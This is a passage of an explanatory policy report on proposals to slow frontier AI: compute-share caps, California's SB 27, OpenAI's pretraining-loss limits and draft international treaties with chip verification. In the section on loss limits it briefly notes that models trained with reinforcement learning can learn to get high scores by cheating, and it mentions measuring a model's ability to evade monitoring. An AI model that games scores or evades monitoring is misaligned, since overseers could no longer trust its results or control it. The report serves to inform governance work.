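In their example of a company without any limit, capabilities research takes 66% of compute, including 2% for customer requests that the company later uses for training. Other customer requests take 19%, monitoring for misuse 4%, and other research 4%, while 7% is idle. Other research is about 6% of all research compute, the same proportion that Anthropic reported for safety. With pacing, capabilities research falls to 20% of total compute and serving customers rises to 51%.

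The hardest part is classifying how compute is used. Dean and Larsen count work as capabilities research if it makes models more capable at all, even if it also makes them safer. This includes running experiments on algorithms, generating training data, and using AI agents for either purpose. They admit that many cases are hard to classify, but think the exact boundary matters little as long as a company cannot make large capability gains with compute assigned to another category.

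The basic method would not be reliable enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong incentive to misreport. Dean and Larsen think additional auditing could keep the error to about 6% even then. If this means six percentage points of total compute, a company that reported 20% might be using 26%. Audits with that margin of error could distinguish 20% from 66%, but would not be accurate enough to enforce small changes in the limit.

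They suggest that companies first put the disclosure in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, since a company has to follow its published framework. The disclosure would later move to financial reports or another channel with stronger penalties for false statements. Even a weak duty to disclose might help, since a chief executive who has to sign the figures would want staff to check them first.

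### What happens when the fleet grows

A limit on the share of compute allows research to grow with the company's fleet of chips. Suppose that a company uses 66% of its fleet for research when a law caps the share at 20%. Its research compute immediately falls by 70%. But once the fleet is 3.3 times as large:

20% × 3.3 = 66% of the original fleet

The company then has as much research compute as it had before the law. How long this takes depends on how fast it adds chips. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If capacity grew as fast as spending, the fleet would reach 3.3 times its original size in about ten months at fourfold growth and thirteen at threefold. Capacity could well grow faster than spending, because newer chips do more work for the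 same money.

The general formula is:

delay in years = ln(old share / capped share) / ln(yearly growth of the fleet)

For a company that starts at 66%, it gives these delays:

| Cap on research share | Fleet grows 3× a year | Fleet grows 4× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5 months | 4 months |
| 20% | 13 months | 10 months |
| 10% | 21 months | 16 months |

A fixed cap therefore delays growth in research compute but does not lower its long-run rate. If the company's total compute grows fourfold a year and the cap is 20%, the company reaches each level of research compute about ten months later than it would without the cap, however long the law stays in force. To stop research compute from growing, a regulator would have to cut the permitted share by three quarters every year, from 20% to 5% and then to about 1%.

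The cap could also affect how many chips a company buys. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company has to use more than half of its chips to serve customers. A company without enough customers would have less reason to buy more chips, which would lengthen the delay. But a company that earned more by serving customers could use the money to expand faster.

Tadepalli's formula gives a rough estimate of the initial effect on progress. If research compute fell from 66% to 20% of the fleet and labour stayed the same, software progress would slow to about 58% of its previous rate. If AI agents did all the research and their numbers fell with the compute available to run them, it would slow to about 30%. So the cap would slow a company more as it automated its research.

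Even a large cut would leave the biggest companies with a lot of compute for research. If each chip ran at the speed Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B, a fifth of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 could do about 4 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, enough for forty training runs of 10^26 FLOP.

### California's SB 27

Becker's bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is a companion to AB 1. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *Analyzing SB 27* but list many weaknesses. They work with the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, and have advised the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's co-sponsors.

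SB 27 would put two limits on a "very large frontier developer". The term covers a company that has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past twelve months, counting compute and staff pay. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's Josh You, so the leading companies should easily exceed the spending threshold.

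The first limit caps the percentage of compute that the company can use for frontier AI research and development, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The bill does not yet specify the percentage.

The second is a waiting period, which Lifland and colleagues call a deployment lag. It starts when a company last changes the parameters of a frontier model, defined here as one trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. During this period, the company may train and evaluate the model, serve it to customers and use it for safety and security. It must not use the model internally to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to materially improve frontier designs or training methods. The length of the waiting period is also still blank.

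Under the waiting period, the AI agents doing research would always be somewhat out of date. Suppose the period lasted six months and each new model made research much faster. A company would have to rely on a model at least six months old, whereas without the rule it could use the new model to build its successor as soon as training ended. Any further training would restart the six months. Lifland and colleagues see the two limits as complementary, because the cap would slow research immediately, while the waiting period would have the most effect once AI systems did nearly all of the research.

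Covered companies would also have to publish "frontier visibility reports" on their models' capabilities, how they allocate compute, and what employees say in surveys about how much AI speeds up their work. The main dates are:

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 1 April 2027 | Cap on research compute and waiting period |
| July 2027 | The Office of Emergency Services can limit progress in other ways, or set a minimum amount of compute for safety |
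| 1 October 2028 | Independent verification of the companies' reports |

To start the limits in April instead of the following January, the legislature would have to pass SB 27 as an urgency measure, which requires a two-thirds majority in both houses.

### Weaknesses that supporters see

Lifland and colleagues think the bill could provide about a year of extra time if all goes well. They worry most about the exemption for models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. A company could run its research agents on new models just below that threshold, and if training methods improve quickly, these might be better than the older, larger models that the waiting period allows. If the research cap also excluded work with these smaller models, the company could avoid much of the cap too.

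How serious this is depends on how fast training efficiency improves. At the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, a new model trained with 10^25 FLOP would match a six-month-old model trained with about 2.4 × 10^25. It would not match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP until that model was about 15 months old, so a waiting period of a few months would still hold back the largest models. But if gains that used to take a year now take six months, the 15 months shrink to about eight. The exemption would also matter more because some of Anthropic's recent models advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP of training. The legislature could apply both limits to every model that a covered company uses for frontier research, and the $1 billion test would still exempt small developers.

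The supporters' other main concern is that the bill would do too little and take effect too late. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gives a median forecast of May 2027 for an AI system that outperforms the best human AI researchers, a month after the limits would begin. His co-authors on the analysis give medians later in 2027. Many experts would consider these forecasts far too early. If AI progress is slower, the April start date matters less, but how the blanks in the bill are filled in matters just as much, because a cap of 60% would hardly affect the company in Dean and Larsen's example.

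Verification would start 18 months after the cap. Until then, no independent auditor would check companies' reports, and the state would have no power to audit the figures itself. At fourfold yearly growth, a company's fleet would be eight times as large by October 2028. A 20% cap would then allow more than twice the research compute the company used before the law.

The bill counts operations but lets each developer choose how to measure them. A company with several types of chip could choose the measurement method, and the division of work among its chips, that gave it the lowest research share. Dean and Larsen's common unit and published conversion rates would make that harder. A company might also get below the $1 billion threshold by moving research to smaller models, because the test counts only spending on models above 10^25 FLOP.

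Outside companies could also do research with a covered developer's newest model. They would face no waiting period, and their work would not count towards the developer's cap. The developer might then obtain the results. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, through court orders and fines for each day of a violation. The maximum fine would be $1 million or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, but that percentage is also blank.

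### Arguments against a cap

SB 27 is so new that most of the arguments against it come from the wider debate about slowing AI. One is that slowing AI would also delay its benefits. Amodei writes in the September essay that his father died of a disease a few years before a cure arrived. A cap would delay better models, though doctors and scientists would keep the existing ones and might even get more computing capacity.

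China is a harder problem because California could do little to enforce a cap on a Chinese developer, and by Dan Wang's estimate American companies lead by only six to nine months. A ten-month delay in research compute is longer than that lead, but it would probably set American companies back by less than ten months, because they also improve their models through human ideas and better data. Chinese developers also learn from American models, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones to some extent. Parrack argues that the United States has room to slow down because of its roughly ninefold advantage in compute. A share cap would leave that advantage in place, though the United States would make less use of it.

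A percentage cap also treats companies unequally, because a developer with more chips could use far more compute for research under the same cap. A laboratory that does mostly research and has few customers would have to leave chips idle, rent them out or use them for other work, while a company with hundreds of millions of users might hardly be affected. An absolute limit on research compute would avoid this and would not rise as a company added chips, but legislators would have to choose a number, and better methods would steadily increase what a company could do within the limit.

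Critics can also object that separating capabilities research from safety research could penalise useful safety work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, made language models better behaved and more useful. Under Dean and Larsen's definition, it would count as capabilities research and compete for the same 20%. The Office of Emergency Services could require a minimum amount of compute for safety, but it would still need a workable definition of what qualifies.

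Finally, Congress could override SB 27. A federal law on model development would be more likely to override a cap on research than to override a reporting duty, because a cap directly restricts how a company develops its models.

### Limits based on pretraining loss

OpenAI's proposal would limit what training achieves, regardless of how much compute it uses. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and suggested that developers use loss, along with other measurements, to set "common limits". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. On 30 November Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that this had materially hurt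 its competitive position. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that their essay names no outside verifier.

OpenAI measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of the training data. This loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems when it reached about 0.76. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted the losses of OpenAI's released models with a line that could bend once. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Models would reach a limit set 0.03 below the best current model's loss in 16 months at the old rate, but in about ten weeks at the new one.

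The acceleration may be partly an artefact. OpenAI acknowledges that it has little held-out code to test on. Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026) mentions a concern that a change in how the models split text into tokens may have affected the scores, but doubts that an artefact explains the shape of the curve.

Loss has one clear advantage over training compute as a basis for a limit. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the compute, the model's FLOP count falls but its loss stays the same, so a limit based on loss still applies. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz thought loss was a much better measure than compute for this reason.

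The main disadvantage of limiting pretraining loss is that loss does not measure gains from reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, replying for Anthropic on 4 December, called loss an excellent research tool but raised this objection to using it as a limit, along with two others. Developers can change the number by changing how they train or test a model, and a limit would encourage them to shift more effort to reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warned "may be a more dangerous path". A model trained this way to get high scores can learn to get them by cheating.

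Kaplan's examples include the three Claude Sonnet models that scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index at nearly equal loss. The differences between OpenAI's models are even larger, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
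| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. Pachocki had also pointed out this problem and wanted limits to include other measurements, so the two companies' positions are closer than they may appear from the exchange. Kaplan would combine measures of general capability, of a model's ability to evade monitoring and of how much AI speeds up AI research. He also proposed sharing data with OpenAI and other developers, and said embedded evaluators might check the results.

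Each company measures loss on its own code, so a loss of 0.80 at OpenAI is not equivalent to 0.80 at Anthropic. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fix this fairly easily with a shared test set. They are more concerned about manipulation. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite loss on ordinary text and could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they would have to inspect the training methods and data to find subtler ones. Despite these concerns, Larsen and colleagues support a loss limit, though they prefer a cap on research compute or a waiting period.

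Progress could jump if any of the three kinds of limit ended suddenly, because each leaves a company with something in reserve. Under a research cap, it has chips it could switch back to research, and under a waiting period, it has models it could start using at once. Under a loss limit, it can keep discovering better training methods without using them in a large run. Larsen and colleagues still think the time gained would usually be worth it, especially if governments lifted the limits gradually. They are most wary of the unused training methods, which are much easier to steal than spare chips and would speed up every other developer if they leaked or were stolen.

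## Draft international agreements that cap training compute

A country that slows its own developers gains only as much time as foreign rivals need to catch up. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause might gain a couple of years if nobody enforced it in other countries. They therefore drafted a global treaty that the United States and China would lead.

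Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose founder co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do so safely, which could take decades. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22 FLOP, and require every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a registered and inspected site.

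### Why these numbers

The drafters would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. So they set the ban's threshold low, at about a third of the compute DeepSeek used for V3, which they considered near the frontier in August 2025. They wanted a margin in case training methods improved.

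That margin has probably disappeared already. If efficiency improves 2.5-fold to sixfold a year, a training run of 10^24 FLOP in December 2026 can match one that took 3.4 to 11 × 10^24 FLOP in August 2025. Even the low end of that range is at least as much compute as DeepSeek used to train V3.

A lower limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. A treaty could not recall those models, but it could stop developers from improving them with a large amount of extra training.

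The monitoring threshold is 10^22 FLOP because models of that size have seemed harmless so far and hobbyists are unlikely to reach it by accident. By monitoring runs between the two thresholds, inspectors would also see how much capability developers were getting from a given amount of compute. They could lower the thresholds if that capability kept rising despite the treaty.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. A lower cluster limit would affect more people and be harder to enforce. The drafters think inspectors could find a site with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect real difficulty finding one with fewer than 100.

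The cluster limit makes the training ban enforceable, because outsiders can count chips but cannot see how many operations went into a model. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s working with 16-bit numbers have a combined speed of:

16 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 = 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s

An unregistered cluster would need about 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach the ban at 10^24 FLOP. The drafters assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, which shortens those times to 7.3 days and two years.

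### Restricting research

Better training methods would undo this arrangement. The drafters use an older estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. To give the same protection, the cluster limit would have to fall just as fast, from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years. At the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimate, that drop would take about a year and a half. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which the drafters think would be wrong even if it were possible.

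The treaty would restrict research that makes general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train, as well as research on more efficient AI chips. Developers training a model above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list. The drafters worry about sudden breakthroughs as much as steady progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

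Officials would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. The drafters estimate that the top companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They cite a precedent in American law, which treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment someone creates it. They admit that a few people with ordinary hardware could still work on a new approach unnoticed.

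AI agents are now a bigger problem for this part of the plan. In August 2025, the drafters thought it was not obvious that running existing models could do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. They warned that once models could automate AI research, a treaty would have to control inference as well as training. A year later, Claude was leading about 26% of Anthropic's AI research work. An agreement signed today would therefore probably need rules on how companies use the models they already have. The drafters are unsure how hard that use would be to monitor, and interviews with human researchers would reveal little about it.

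### Higher caps and what they are for

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. The four that cap training compute are the MIRI draft, Andrea Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path*, Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, and the "Compute Pause Button" proposed in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). The other four are mainly about verification.

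| Proposal | Training ban (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring (FLOP) | Limits on computing speed, in H100s | Meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^24 | 10^22 | Monitoring above 16 | Superintelligence, and AI that could automate the research leading to it |
| Compute Pause Button | 10^25 | None given | None given | AI too powerful to control |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | Licence above about 100, ban above about 10,000 | Superintelligence |
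| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 10^25 | Licence above about 1,000, ban above about 100,000 | Human-level general AI and superintelligence |

A ban at 10^27 FLOP would not have stopped any model with a public estimate, since the largest, Grok 4, took about half that much. The ban assumes that dangerous models will need more compute than any model so far. Some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took less than a tenth of the cap, so most of the control over dangerous models would have to come from the licences required above 10^25 FLOP. The MIRI draft avoids relying on that assumption by setting a cap a thousand times lower, which would rule out most new frontier models. If training efficiency improves three- to sixfold a year, the difference between the two caps equals four to six years of progress.

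Al Ramiah and colleagues treat 10^25 FLOP as a typical starting figure and want an expert panel to revise it. The panel could lower the cap whenever a model reached a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than earlier models needed. Al Ramiah and colleagues oppose using test results to trigger a pause directly, because tests cannot reveal dangers nobody has thought to look for.

### Finding the chips

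Such an agreement needs inspectors to track new chips, find existing ones and check what registered chips are doing. Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking new chips and checking registered ones are achievable, and that finding hidden chips will be the first of the three tasks to become impossible as the compute thresholds fall.

New chips are the easiest to follow because so few companies can make them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* reports that many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, compared with between 6 and 59 for each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would track each chip from the factory to a registered site, and any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

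Each country would have 120 days to find its existing clusters of chips, move them to declared sites and submit a register, which it would update every 90 days. Sales records would give inspectors a good start. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. But inspectors could know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI, which looked only for large facilities, has located about 15% of the chips.

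Satellites can find many of the others by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs a cooling plant that stands out on a fairly small building. In one test, an automated classifier recognised all the data centres above 10 megawatts in the sample but none of the smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100-equivalents resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

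Electricity records have the same weakness. Perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres draw more than 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, and many factories and cryptocurrency mines use power just as steadily. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a government could deliberately hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

The MIRI draft therefore has to control clusters about 600 times smaller than the ones satellites can reliably find. At 40% utilisation, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about three days, but would need almost eight years to reach 10^27. A high cap is far easier to verify, but it leaves less room for error about which models are dangerous.

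The treaty would depend heavily on people to reveal sites too small for satellites to see. It would protect whistleblowers from retaliation, cancel any confidentiality agreement that stopped them reporting a violation, and offer them and their families asylum. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of a formal demand, up to 20 times a year. But each demand would need the agreement of every member of the treaty's Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, and the other would have to rely on its intelligence agencies. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes that developers could weaken limits on training compute by spreading training over many small sites. It recommends whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and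 limits on the memory and computing speed of clusters.

### Checking what registered chips do

Owners could keep their chips and keep running existing models. Before a training run above 10^22 FLOP, a developer would have to show officials its code, data and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic would then show whether the chips were doing what the operator had declared, and inspectors could repeat parts of the work to confirm it. Owners would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify.

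The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already works in a similar way, with over 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. AI chips are harder to check, since the same chip can serve customers in the morning and train a banned model in the afternoon. Ansari's 2026 taxonomy of hardware-level governance rates how close each technique is to use:

| Technique | What it would show or do | Readiness |
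|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Which chips are present, and how the site uses them | Available now |
| Power monitoring | Where large computing sites are | Available now, but cannot tell AI from other heavy computing |
| Customs and trade data | Where chips have gone, including through middlemen | Available now |
| Automated classification of workloads | Whether chips are training a model | Available if the operator cooperates |
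| Register of individual chips | Who holds each chip | Needs engineering |
| Timed signals to each chip | Roughly where a chip is | Needs engineering |
| Meter on the chip | How many operations it has done | Needs research and development |
| Proof of training | Whether a declared run really produced a model | Needs research and development |
| Off-switch in the chip | Disables a chip whose licence has expired | Needs research and development |
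| Approval codes from several governments | Prevents a large run from starting without all of them | Speculative |

For a proof of training, a developer would save copies of the model at intervals during the run. An inspector could then repeat short stretches of the run and check that each copy led to the next. H100s already have counters that could help measure how much computation they do, but Nvidia built these to find faults, and a determined owner could falsify them.

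Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure hardware controls, and another four years to get them into enough chips. A treaty signed soon would therefore have to start with inspectors in data centers. This would be intrusive and expensive, but governments already know how to do it.

The hardware would not have to be unbreakable. A government with a specialised laboratory could defeat the protections on one chip but would struggle to do so on thousands without leaving traces. Ansari thinks a standard like the IAEA's, under which inspectors can detect tampering afterwards, is more realistic than perfect security.

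### If a country cheats or leaves

A country that kept its data centres could break the ban quickly. At the speed per chip that Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B, Colossus 2 could do 10^24 FLOP in about half an hour, so monthly inspections could not prevent a violation. To reduce this danger, the drafters considered destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided that the benefits of running existing models were worth the extra risk, as long as inspectors watched the chips continuously.

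Treaty members would first respond to violations with sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, members could sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize its chips or, as a last resort, destroy them by military force. A country could leave only after giving a year's notice and handing over or disabling its large clusters and chipmaking machines. The drafters acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

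Threats of force might deter a small country, but neither the United States nor China could safely bomb the other's data centres, so their compliance with the treaty would have to rest on self-interest. The drafters argue that leaders who understood the risk would see that nobody wins a race to superintelligence, because a system out of control would also threaten the country that built it. Governments that doubt this danger would think the race could be won and would have good reason to cheat.

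The treaty also gives countries a reason to join, because generally only members could buy AI chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a similar non-proliferation agreement, in which a country's access to advanced chips would depend on inspectors certifying its regulation. Most countries would have a strong incentive to join because they make no advanced chips. The incentive is weaker for China, which already expects to be cut off and is building its own supply.

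### Concentrated power and lost research

Critics can reasonably object to giving two governments control over the world's AI computing. No other country would initially have a vote on the Executive Council, and any government could abuse the power to track researchers and inspect private data centres. The drafters concede that the treaty creates some routes to authoritarianism, but reply that continuing on the current path is worse, because superintelligence could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. Narrow legal powers, joint control and transparency would reduce the risk of abuse.

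The comparison persuades only someone who already expects superintelligence fairly soon. It also gives other countries little reason to accept rules made in Washington and Beijing. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist any system that lets foreign governments switch their chips off. Requiring several governments to approve a shutdown might help, but nobody has worked out the details.

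The other major drawback is lost research. The drafters accept that the treaty gives up benefits and try to limit the loss. People could still use existing models, and research on particular applications such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars could continue. The treaty's technical body could even permit training runs above 10^24 FLOP for such purposes. But the treaty would prevent the development of a better general-purpose model, which might help with thousands of problems at once.

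Whether the treaty is worth those sacrifices depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is. The drafters argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify it, and cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, assuming that AI came to outperform people at every task. They also oppose waiting for clearer evidence, because a dangerous model might already exist by then. They think a shorter pause might reduce the risk substantially, but might not leave enough time to solve the technical problems.

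### Where diplomacy stands

No government has proposed anything close to an international cap on training compute. The most prominent call for an agreement came from António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged countries to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres told the Security Council the next day that companies building AI should face the same accountability as the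 makers of aircraft and medicines. None of these reports mentions a cap on compute.

Many countries at the summit wanted more computing power. Participants proposed shared regional pools of chips, especially for poorer countries, and an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control. The two aims are compatible under a treaty like MIRI's, since a regional pool could be a registered site for running existing models.

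The signatories of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from 9 November, include six countries, among them France and Canada, and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

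The American government has so far preferred voluntary measures. In September President Trump and several technology executives reached an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). The same article reports that the heads of Nvidia and Meta oppose a slowdown.

Scher and colleagues did not expect governments to adopt their treaty soon and described a gradual route to it. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration on responsible AI, building on their 2024 agreement to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons, and would start tracking chips. They would then confidentially tell each other each year about their most dangerous systems and the locations of their data centres, and give notice of very large training runs. Caps would come only after they had tested ways of checking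 each other's compliance. The incident alerts in the Paris Call resemble the first of these stages, but the United States and China, on which the plan depends, have not joined it.
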